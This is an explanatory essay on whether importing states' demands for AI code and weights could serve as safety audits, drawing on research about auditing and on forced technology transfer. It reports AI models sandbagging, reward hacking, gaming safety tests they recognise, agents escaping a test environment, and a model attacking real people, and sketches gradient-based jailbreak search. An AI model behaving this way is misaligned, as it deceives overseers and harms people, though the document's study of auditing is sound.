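# Can disclosure required for market access serve as an AI safety audit?

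## What is disclosed, to whom, and what would make it an audit

Compulsory disclosure is a legal or practical requirement that a firm reveal non-public technical material to a government, or to a body the government names. Some governments have used it as a market-access condition, which a foreign firm must meet before it may import, sell or operate a product in the country. Exporting countries mostly regard such conditions as a way of extracting technology. A government that controls entry to a large market could, in principle, also use them to make developers let outside experts examine the inner workings of the most capable AI systems, which these experts seldom get to do.

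Suppose a company has trained a large AI model in one country and wants to sell it in another. The government of the second country (the importing state) requires the company to deliver the model's source code and weights to a ministry first. The company complies, and its home government, which has jurisdiction over it, does not intervene. A few weeks later, the ministry holds a great deal of information about the model, but nobody has audited it yet.

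The case is hypothetical, and the nearest real one concerns phones. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, *India proposes requiring smartphone makers to share source code with govt* (2026), India was considering a package of 83 security standards under which designated Indian labs would analyse phone makers' source code. The IT ministry and the manufacturers' association both denied that there was any such demand. *No demand for source code, say phone makers* (2026) explains most of the contradiction. An Indian security standard of April 2023 did call for test labs to review source code, but India never enforced it, and an official memorandum of June 2025 removed the wording. Some of the industry's own documents were still written as if the old version applied. In place of the review, the memorandum calls for an internal test report that leaves out intellectual property and counts vulnerabilities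 by level of risk.

### What the company would hand over

Source code is the human-readable text of a program. Irion (2022) explains in *Algorithms Off-limits?*, a legal study of trade rules on software, that a computer has to convert this text into machine-readable object code before running it. In ordinary software, the text largely determines what the program does. If a tax program applies the wrong rate, a patient reader can find the line where someone typed it. Irion cites the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which American academics went through the code and identified the section responsible for the cheating on nitrogen oxide emissions.

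The code of a current AI model sets out a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. The output is y = f(x, w), where x is the input, f is the procedure in the code and w stands for all the weights together. Programmers don't enter w by hand. A training process starts from more or less random values and repeatedly adjusts them until the outputs fit the training examples or score well on some measure of quality. Two models can therefore share nearly all their code and behave quite differently. Someone who gets f without w is in about the position of someone who knows that a line has the form y = ax + b but doesn't know a or b.

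The weights, with enough code to run them, are far more useful. Anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model without permission, test it for as long as they like, and retrain it, for instance to remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests. But nobody can read weights the way the academics read Volkswagen's code, because weights contain no line where a reader could find a wrong rate.

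Code review can still find faults in a commercial AI product, because the product includes a good deal of conventional software around the model, such as input and output filters or routing rules that decide which of several models answers a question. But the review covers a smaller share of the product's behaviour than it would in a tax program.

That leaves the training data (the text, images and other material the model learned from) and the documentation (the written record of how the developer built and tested the model). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists the information a developer might open to outsiders, which includes far more than code and weights. It lists internal safety test results with the prompts and scoring rules behind them, logs from systems in use, records of how the company allocated its computing power, and board minutes. It also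 lists different versions of the same model, because the safeguards on the version customers use can hide what the underlying model can do.

Researchers classify access to a model as black-box (inputs and outputs only), grey-box (some internal information) or white-box (full weights, architecture and the intermediate values the model computes as it runs, called activations). Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model. The ministry's drives give it white-box access to one version of one model and almost no outside-the-box access.

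### Who receives it

The effect of a disclosure demand depends heavily on who receives the material. Exporters worry most about disclosure to a local business partner. Irion traces the trade rules against compelled disclosure to worries about forced technology transfer, which is pressure on a foreign firm to pass technology to local firms or the state as a condition of entering a market. A local partner may well have engineers who can understand a model, but it has strong commercial reasons to learn how to build one and little reason to publish the faults of a product it helps to sell.

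A regulator can have better motives than a partner, and it has legal powers that a partner lacks, such as the power to keep a product off the market. But exporters are not the only ones who distrust regulators. During the Indian dispute, the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, rejected any regime that effectively gives the state access to confidential source code, according to Business Recorder. A regulator's leverage also depends on which state it belongs to. *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026) describes an American request to an American company for models to review. A home government already has jurisdiction over the developer and need not trade market access for cooperation. An importing state has less leverage, which is why a market-access condition is attractive to it.

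An escrow agent is a neutral third party that holds a copy and releases it only on agreed conditions. Businesses that depend on a software supplier use escrow so they can maintain the software if the supplier fails. For AI, the release condition might be a serious accident or a court order. The agent doesn't need to understand the model and doesn't evaluate it. Escrow makes a later audit possible, but it also creates another copy to guard.

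Disclosure is broadest when a developer releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. Any researcher can then examine the model, and anyone else can run or alter it. Neither the company nor a government can take the weights back once they are published, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* points out. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control at publication but thinks export controls can still help, though only at the right chokepoints.

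The official recipient may also pass the material on. If a rule names only the ministry, the ministry can hand the drives to a state laboratory, and the laboratory can hire a contractor.

### What turns access into an audit

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) quotes a definition of auditability under which disclosure lets third parties "probe, understand, and review the algorithm's behavior". Auditability is a property of a system, and compulsory disclosure can plausibly supply some of it. An audit is an assessment of a system or its developer against stated criteria, carried out by someone independent of the developer and ending in a reported conclusion. To be useful as a safety check, it also needs a competent auditor, sufficient access and some consequence that follows from the result. The ministry in the example has part of the access and would have to find the other elements elsewhere.

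An audit first needs criteria specific enough to test a model against. "Safe" is too vague, but "gives no useful help with making a nerve agent, even after a hundred hours of attempts by specialists" is closer to something an auditor could report on. AI has few settled standards of this kind, and shipping a model's weights to another country does not create them. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing integrated AI systems, makes adherence to a standard or certification one of its three conditions for an audit, and found that fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established one. More than 66% of the audits in the review were concepts or proposals. It concludes that work in this field looks more like evaluation, meaning measurement of what a system does, than formal auditing.

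Compulsory disclosure has a real advantage in independence, because developers often choose and pay their own assessors. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a scale that runs from self-review, through a second team in the same organisation and a separate organisation paid by the developer, to a third party such as a regulator or insurer. A foreign ministry would rank near the top. But the scale measures distance from the developer, and a ministry can have interests of its own, for example in a domestic AI industry that would like to see how the foreign model works. Brundage and colleagues ask for auditors free of political as well as commercial influence, which is a harder test for a ministry to pass.

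The same protocol scores each audit on the party doing the auditing (P), the technical substrate (S) and the evidence (E). The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so excellent evidence cannot make up for a compromised auditor. Disclosing a model's full weights might raise E a good deal without changing the overall grade.

A competent audit takes money as well as expertise, because running a large model through thousands of tests requires specialised hardware and people who know what to look for. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) treats model access, data and computing power as three resources that vary together, and argues that the debate over access has tended to neglect the other two. With more data and computing power, an auditor can test more extensively and be more confident in the findings. A ministry with the model's weights and a small budget may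 learn less than a well-equipped team that can only send the model questions, though that depends on what they are trying to find out.

Even the access may not be enough for an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction error", drawing conclusions about the whole from an examination of one part. Danger can come from how a company guards its systems or uses them internally, and neither is visible in a file of weights. Auditors also have to confirm that the company has held back nothing important. The ministry would at least want to know that its copy matches the model customers use. It would also have to keep checking, since developers constantly change their products and an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

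An audit also requires someone to report a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want the report to state its scope, its level of assurance, its reasoning, and the conditions under which the conclusion holds. Where secrets are at stake, they want a redacted version for outsiders. A ministry that studies the model and keeps its findings to itself may help its own security services, but buyers of the product learn nothing from its work.

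The importing state can always impose a consequence by refusing the sale, but an audit needs a rule that makes permission to sell depend on the finding. If the company may sell once it has delivered the files, it passes regardless of what they contain.

### The argument in six premises

Someone who wants importing states to get AI systems audited by demanding code and weights has to defend six claims.

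1. The disclosed material is useful for judging safety. It may not be, if the state asks for source code out of habit and most of the behaviour comes from the weights.
2. The material reaches independent and competent auditors. A ministry could pass it to a favoured local company, or leave it in the locked room because nobody on the staff can use it.
3. Trade law allows the demand. Many recent trade agreements have a source-code clause, which bars governments from requiring access to, or transfer of, foreign firms' source code, and the exceptions may not cover a general condition on sales.
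4. The importing state can obtain the material. The company may prefer to give up the market, or its home government may forbid the handover.
5. The added risk of theft and spread is acceptable. Each copy is another target, and theft of a dangerous model's weights means proliferation: the capability spreads to actors who could not have built it themselves.
6. No safer route gives as much. Auditors might learn nearly all of it through in-place inspection, meaning examination on equipment the developer controls, so that no copy leaves.

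The claim about obtaining the material can be shaky even between allies. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). By mid-October it had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). At about the same time, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the administration had not published its AI framework, and that it was unclear whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. This was about early access for a friendly country's testers. A less friendly country that demanded a permanent copy of the weights would presumably meet more resistance.

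The argument needs all six claims to be true. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance of all six would be about 26%. But they are not independent, and making one more likely can make another less likely. A state that asks for weights instead of code gets something more useful, but the developer will resist more and thieves will have more reason to steal it. If the state settles for documents, the developer is more likely to agree and there is less to steal, but the auditors have to take more on trust. Sending the material to a private auditor instead of a ministry might ease several of these problems. Brundage and colleagues think competing governments are unlikely to give each other deep access, and suggest independent auditors as go-betweens. If both governments trust the auditor, the importing state may not need to hold a copy.

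## What auditors can learn from code, weights and other records

The first claim in the argument, that the disclosed material is useful for judging safety, holds for some safety questions more than others. A ministry may want to know whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, and access to the weights helps a good deal in finding out. The weights hardly help to establish whether the developer knew of a serious fault and sold the product anyway, because the answer is in the company's records.

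### What each item can show

Inference code is the software that runs a finished model. It often contains the standing instructions that the developer places ahead of each customer's message, along with the filters and routing rules. An auditor can read it to check whether an advertised filter exists, which requests go through it and what happens when it blocks one. But someone has to run the system to find out how often a dangerous request gets past the filter and how the model answers when one does.

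Training code is the software that produced the weights. It includes the scoring rules that determine which of the model's attempts the training process reinforces, and a careless rule can show an auditor what to check in the model. For example, if a model learned programming under a rule that gave full marks to any program that passed its tests, an auditor would want to check whether the model now writes programs that merely recognise the tests, which the code alone can't show. Training code is probably also among the things a competitor would most like to see. Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that, resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

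Training data can reveal behaviour that is hard to discover by questioning the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted odd behaviours in language models to compare ways of finding them. They trained half the models on 6,000 sample conversations, of which 3,000 showed the behaviour. Anyone with those conversations could probably spot the behaviour in an afternoon. An AI agent that could only chat with the finished models identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts.

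The training data of a large commercial model is far too big to read, so an auditor would search it for specific material. This could include dangerous biology that the developer says it removed, and questions from published safety tests, because a model that has seen the answers can score well without being safe. Cen and Alur note that white-box access typically excludes the training data, so a state that demands "code and weights" shouldn't expect to receive the data.

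Internal test results are the easiest way to learn what the developer already knows. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders who see a company's results and methods can find its blind spots and badly chosen danger thresholds. They also note that outsiders often can't verify what the company tells them. An auditor with a copy of the weights can rerun a sample of the tests and compare the scores. The developer would have to disclose the prompts, settings and exact version it tested, because otherwise a mismatch might only reflect a difference in setup.

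Auditors need records to answer safety questions about past events. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. With the weights, they could have queried the model, but they would still have needed logs to establish what the agents did.

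Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to interview staff and examine models that a company uses internally and never sells. A condition on sales would be poorly suited to that, because it applies to products at the border.

### What white-box access adds

Much of the argument for deeper access goes back to Casper, Ezell and colleagues' *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Audits of the most advanced systems then relied mainly on black-box access. Casper and colleagues argued that white-box access lets auditors attack a model more strongly, interpret it more thoroughly, and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples. They also argued for outside-the-box access.

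Even grey-box access can save an auditor a lot of work. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and a developer can show the auditor these numbers without showing the weights. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. An auditor who collects 1,000 answers has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. With the probabilities, the auditor can use a single run to calculate how likely that answer is, but only if somebody has thought to check for it.

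White-box access gives the auditor a better way to look for prompts that defeat a model's refusals. Without the weights, the auditor has to guess at wordings and try them. With the weights w, the auditor can choose an answer y* that the model should refuse to give and calculate the gradient of log p(y* | x, w) with respect to the prompt x, which indicates which changes to the prompt would make that answer more likely. The auditor makes the most promising change, recalculates, and repeats until the model gives the answer or progress stops. A successful prompt is often gibberish, but it proves that the refusal can fail. Failing to find such a prompt by guessing would not show that none exists.

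Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model has but doesn't display. Auditors can use it to check for sandbagging, which is when a model conceals its capabilities in a test. The auditor takes a test on which the model does badly, trains the model briefly on one or two correct answers, and runs the test again. One or two answers can't teach a model a subject such as chemistry, so a large rise in its score suggests that it already had the knowledge.

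*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest in which a blue team tried to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in five models prepared by a red team. The red team trained two of the models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The blue team, of three or four people, spent 160 person-hours studying transcripts, prompts and readings of the models' activations. It identified one of the sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. After another 80 person-hours, now with permission to fine-tune the models, it classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

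Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, which made the results hard for the blue team to interpret. This might not matter much to a safety regulator that wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because it needs the restored score and doesn't have to determine whether the model was hiding anything.

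Training reliably restored the hidden ability only when the demonstration came from the same kind of task. An auditor who suspects that a model is concealing knowledge of nerve agents therefore needs someone who knows the right answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons. Their contests covered only ten models and one blue team.

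White-box access also lets an auditor read the model's activations, the list of numbers h that each layer produces as the model processes text. Using activations from answers already known to be honest or deceptive, the auditor trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. The simplest kind of probe finds a direction v for which v · h tends to be high in deceptive answers and low in honest ones. The auditor can then calculate v · h for an answer whose honesty is in doubt. In the sandbagging contest, probes correctly indicated deception in one model across many tasks, and Taylor and colleagues judged them much more effective than black-box methods. But the double negatives also caused probes to indicate deception in honest models.

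Auditors can also edit the activations while the model is running, a technique called steering. They record activations from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as honest and dishonest ones, and take the difference between them as v. Then they give the model a different prompt and replace the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the size of the change. If v captures honesty, the model should become more candid. When Sheshadri and colleagues tried this, the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. With steering, the agent found the planted behaviour in 22.3% of attempts, compared with 35.5% with plain chat.

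### Experiments with hidden objectives

Marks and colleagues tested the value of access more directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They used a model whose objective was reward hacking (getting high training scores without doing what its designers wanted) and trained it to conceal this. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of them found it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* reports that teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model through an API (the interface that outside programs use) failed.

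This result is weaker support for handing over weights than it looks, because there were only four teams and the successful ones also had access to the training data. We can't tell from it how a team would have done with the weights alone, which is roughly what a ministry would get. Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to a model from information about it, and the highest of their three access levels requires a lot of both.

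*AuditBench* repeats the exercise on a much larger scale, with an AI agent in place of the human teams. It has 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to disclose them. The behaviours include flattery, invented citations and a covert preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

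The three best tools raised the success rate from 35.5% to between 51.6% and 58.0% without using the model's internals. In these tools, a second AI model wrote a wide variety of prompts. Some supplied the first words of the target's answer, and others asked it to continue a text without the usual chat format. White-box tools, which do use the model's internals, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the more thorough training against confession.

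This result weakens the case for disclosure less than it appears to. The winning tools count as black-box because they use only inputs and outputs, but they require control over the raw text that goes into the model. A public chat product may not offer that control, whereas an auditor with a copy of the model has it automatically. The agent also made poor use of what the white-box tools found. In one case, a tool pointed to features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which bore directly on the planted behaviour, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Human specialists might make better use of such findings.

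The results for the hardest models are more worrying because success averaged 22.2% across the tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer that trained a model to conceal information could probably hide it from many auditors, even after giving them the weights.

### When more testing can replace deeper access

Some auditors doubt that deep access is worth demanding. mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by someone who audits algorithms from the outside for a living, dismisses Casper and colleagues' paper as the result of academics writing about work done mostly outside academia. Cen and Alur defend black-box access more mildly, as the minimum that any auditor should have. Such access gives concrete evidence about the system, and the findings hold for how the system would behave in practice, whatever its inner workings.

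*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* offers a way to measure the tradeoffs behind this disagreement. The researchers choose a task with known answers and train a probe to act as the auditor. They vary the depth of access ℓ, the number of queries n and the size of the probe p, which stands for computing power. For every combination, they record the best score, P(ℓ, n, p). Combinations with the same score form a level curve. If a curve connects deep access and few queries with shallow access and many queries, an auditor can trade depth of access for queries and still get the same score.

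They applied this to three tasks. In the bias task, the probe estimates the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|, where A marks the group. In the swapped-answer task, a dishonest developer returns the model's response to a different input, and the probe has to detect the swap. In the lie task, the probe predicts whether a language model's reply is a lie. Scores for the last two tasks are AUROC values, the probability that the probe ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

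| Task | Deeper access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias between two groups (error) | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts it by 0.04 to 0.10, if the probe is fairly large | Cuts it by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Swapped answers (AUROC) | 0.50 from final answers alone; the raw score adds 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the one nearest the input 0.05 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model, but only with deeper access | Rarely helps |
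| Lies (AUROC) | The hidden layer nearest the output adds 0.13, each further layer 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts adds 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | A probe 25 times larger adds at most 0.035 |

Bias is a property of a model's outputs, so an auditor with enough queries hardly needs anything else, and a state worried about discrimination has little reason to demand weights. For detecting lies, more data can replace most, but not all, of the access to a model's internals. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. How much access data can replace also depends on the model. With one made by the French company Mistral, extra data could make up for the missing layers.

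The swapped answers matter most where the auditor doesn't trust the developer. Collecting more final answers would not have helped, because the developer had picked plausible ones. A ministry that runs its own copy avoids this trick, provided the copy is genuine. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits, and an auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

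The bias and swapping experiments used small classifiers with five inputs, so their numbers may not apply to large language models. The access scale stops at activations, so it doesn't measure what an auditor gains from fine-tuning the model or seeing its training data, the kinds of access that matter most in the hidden-objective and sandbagging experiments.

### What public weights have revealed

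A developer that releases an open-weight model has already published most of what the ministry in the example wants. Researchers can therefore use such models to test what outsiders can do with full weights, and much of the research above depended on them. Sheshadri's and Taylor's groups both built their test models from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Taylor's group included staff of the AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government. The lie-detection experiment, by academics at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, used open-weight models from four developers. All these researchers could retrain models or read their activations without asking the developer, and others can repeat the work on the same weights.

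Even an auditor with full access to a model's weights may have a lie detector that works only on the kinds of lie it was trained on. In tests with full access to activations and the most data, probes scored 0.99 on average on the kind of lie they had trained on, but 0.67 on other kinds. For two of the models, scores were close to chance on lies in which a model under pressure chooses a different answer from its usual one. Deeper access sometimes made detection worse, perhaps because the probe had learned the peculiarities of its training examples.

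Auditors of a real model also have no list of its quirks to check their findings against. Sheshadri and colleagues knew which quirks they had planted, but they acknowledge that Llama may have had others of its own, which would complicate the scoring if their agent found them. They couldn't list those quirks even with the complete weights. An auditor who searches a downloaded model and finds nothing can't tell from the weights whether the model has no quirks or the search missed them.

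Training records would narrow this down and help auditors decide whether the developer is to blame. Taylor and colleagues point out that a developer can cause sandbagging by accident, for example by trying to remove a dangerous ability with a method that only suppresses it. If fine-tuning brings the ability back, the auditor knows that it is there, but has to see what the developer did to learn whether they hid it or honestly tried to delete it.

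### Models that suspect a test

Black-box tests rely on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would in use, and that assumption is getting weaker. In the post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are eroding. In 96% of runs of one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

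The lab Neo Research found the same tendency in two open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

Suppose a model cheats on 30% of tasks that it takes to be real and on 5% of tasks that it suspects are tests. If it suspects a test in 96% of an auditor's runs, the auditor will measure a cheating rate of 0.96 × 5% + 0.04 × 30% = 6%. Customers whose tasks never arouse its suspicion will see a rate of 30%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the auditor's estimate more precise but leave it near 6%.

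Those figures are invented, but something similar may already be happening. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, and in 7% when peralice added a line to tell it that the task was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

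But in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests with the same models in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model what the test was for, whether or not that was true, made a large difference, while telling it only that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. So an auditor can't assume that a model does better in tests than in real use and adjust the results down. The auditor has to measure the gap, which requires records of how the model behaves with real customers, and a delivery of code and weights doesn't include them.

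Bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence than good behaviour, and it remains good evidence even when the model suspects it is being tested. During an AI Security Institute evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as an important sign of failure, whatever the model believes about its surroundings.

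White-box access is useful because a model can represent internally that it is being tested even when its written output doesn't mention it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) describes how Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos 5.2 during its automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse. An outside auditor with the weights could try to find out by steering the model away from the idea that it is being tested and rerunning the test.

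Auditors also have a growing reason to read models' internals, because written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how models reach their answers. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of these changes are coming faster than they anticipated.

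### What a regulator would need to use its copy

The first requirement is hardware. At two bytes per weight, a common format, Llama 3.3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, which just fits on two of Nvidia's H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes and needs at least 25 such chips just to hold them. Standard fine-tuning of all the weights requires about 16 bytes for each, or about 200 chips for the larger model, because training also has to store corrections and running averages. Auditors can avoid most of the extra memory use by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small add-on, as Sheshadri and colleagues did.

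Skilled staff may be harder to find than chips. The blue team in the sandbagging contest used 240 person-hours, or about a week and a half for four people working full time. Its members were specialists who had prepared their methods beforehand, and they still misjudged three of the five models. A regulator would need similar specialists, as well as engineers to keep a large model running and experts in chemistry, biology or computer security to write the demonstrations and judge the answers.

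AI agents can take over some of the searching. In the *AuditBench* experiments, they carried out more than 11,000 separate investigations, which no human team could have done. But the agents needed a lot of help. Sheshadri and colleagues gave them a tool for continuing raw text, and in two thirds of the runs the agents never used it. The raw readings of activations were too long and noisy for the agents, so the researchers had to build several stages of filtering. A regulator that relies on agents still has to employ people who can provide this kind of help.

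A copy would give the regulator more time than outside evaluators usually get. The AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. A ministry with its own copy could spend months on one model, redesigning tests that gave odd results and running them again, though the developer might well be selling a newer version by then.

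## How forced technology transfer works and what it produced

A regulator with enough chips and specialists could learn a lot from a copy of a foreign model, but the material may end up elsewhere. The argument's second claim is that disclosed material reaches independent and competent auditors. Decades of forced technology transfer provide evidence of where such material goes. In China, the main case in the recent dispute, much of the technology went to local companies that wanted to make similar products.

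Lawyers disagree about what "forced technology transfer" covers. Yu (2022), in *The U.S.-China Forced Technology Transfer Dispute*, notes that broad definitions include everything from economic espionage to compulsory licensing, in which a state lets others use an invention without its owner's consent. Yu also cites a narrower definition by the legal scholar Julia Ya Qin, who applies the term whenever a government requires a foreign firm to share proprietary information to do business in the country. Qin distinguishes disclosure that officials compel through administrative procedures from transfer that results from limits on foreign ownership. Demanding an AI model's weights before permitting a sale is an administrative procedure, but most of the evidence about what recipients did with foreign technology comes from ownership limits.

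### How governments get companies to share

A cap on foreign ownership can lead to technology transfer even if the rule never mentions technology. For decades, China let foreign car makers own at most half of a Chinese car factory, so each had to form a joint venture with a local partner. The partner's managers and engineers worked in the plant and had to learn how to run it. Many partners also made cars under their own brands, and nothing stopped their engineers from using what they had learned in the joint venture to make those cars.

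Governments can also set the terms of licensing contracts. Under Chinese regulations that Yu describes, a foreign supplier was liable if its technology infringed someone else's rights. Any improvement belonged to whoever made it, and the supplier could not forbid the recipient to make or use improvements. A joint venture could keep using the technology after its technology contract expired. American officials objected that a Chinese licensee could improve a process, patent the improvement and then stop the American inventor from using it. Yu cites a more sympathetic explanation for the liability rule, that the Chinese government thought small local factories needed protection from giant American suppliers.

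Administrative approvals give officials another way to obtain technology. A company may need a permit to build a plant or sell a product, and the agency that issues it may have good reasons to ask how the plant or product works. Irion quotes a description of the trade complaint that officials use registration, certification and approval procedures to ask for sensitive information they don't appear to need. The company often can't tell which questions are necessary. It also can't see who reads the answers, and if the agency consults outside experts, some of them may work for a competitor.

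The pressure can also be informal. An official might mention over lunch that an application would move faster if the local partner had the engineering drawings. The Office of the US Trade Representative reported in 2018 that China's methods had become more implicit, and that officials often gave instructions orally and "behind closed doors". Yu also cites another American agency's 2011 finding that companies reportedly struggled to get a joint venture approved without a technology transfer agreement.

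Companies accept such terms partly because their rivals might. Suppose two foreign manufacturers could earn $10 billion between them in a market, but a company that shares its technology would eventually lose $3 billion in business to local firms that learn from it. If both refuse and the government gives way, they earn $5 billion each. If only one refuses, the other takes the whole market and keeps $7 billion after the loss. If both share, each keeps $2 billion. Whatever its rival does, each company earns more by sharing, so both share and earn less than they would have if both had refused.

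The figures are invented, but the example helps explain why people argue about the word "forced", since each company signs by choice. Yu quotes the economist Lawrence Lau, who considers technology sharing in a joint venture voluntary because the investor can weigh the benefits of a local partner against the costs. The business scholars Dan Prud'homme and Max von Zedtwitz take a similar view of most of the Chinese policies, except those that leave a company no choice.

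### The American findings and China's denial

In August 2017, the Trump administration opened an investigation of China under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the president to impose sanctions over unfair trade practices. According to a White House memorandum, the investigators held a public hearing and received about 70 written submissions from companies, trade associations, law firms and academics. They published their findings in March 2018. The first, as the trade representative's office (USTR) later summarised it, was that China used joint-venture requirements, limits on foreign shareholdings, and review and licensing procedures to require or pressure American companies to transfer technology. Other findings concerned China's licensing rules and state-backed hacking of American firms.

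The law firm King & Spalding reports that the investigators put the harm to the US economy at $50 billion a year or more. That figure covers all the practices together, including hacking, where companies lose designs without disclosing anything as a condition of market access. It therefore can't serve as an estimate of what disclosure requirements cost.

The informal pressure was much harder to prove than the published regulations, which anyone could read. Yu quotes the journalist Paul Blustein, who describes the evidence that companies had to give up technology for market access as circumstantial at best. Yu also quotes the legal scholar Lee Jyh-an, who thinks the United States tolerated the practice for almost forty years partly because it was hard to prove. Companies that still needed Chinese permits also had a reason not to complain in public.

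China has consistently denied the accusation. A 2018 government white paper, covered in China Daily's *White paper clarifies 6 key facts about China-US trade, economic ties*, argues that foreign companies moved production to China voluntarily, to enter a new market, cut costs and earn money from their technologies for longer. A second white paper, from June 2019, repeated the denial, as reported in China IP News' *US Accusing China of IP Theft, Forced Technology Transfer Utterly Unfounded*. Some outsiders partly agreed. Project Syndicate's *The Myth of China's Forced Technology Transfer* accepts that the policy existed but argues that critics vastly overestimate both its effects and the amount of force involved.

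The two governments could be describing the same contracts, because a foreign company may negotiate price freely with its partner and still be unable to enter the market without one. China's point about earning money for longer is also plausible, because a company that has to share technology will prefer to share what is near the end of its profitable life. An AI developer would have the same incentive to deliver last year's model, which would be of limited use to an auditor assessing this year's.

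### New laws, and a dispute about unwritten ones

In March 2018, the United States brought part of its case to the World Trade Organization (WTO), challenging the published licensing rules under TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. Yu considers the case weak. Its strongest argument was that the rules applied only to technology crossing the border and so treated foreign owners worse than Chinese ones. But TRIPS negotiators had probably never discussed who should own improvements or pay for infringement. A WTO panel would also have struggled to tell whether a foreign company's price already included a charge for the extra rights.

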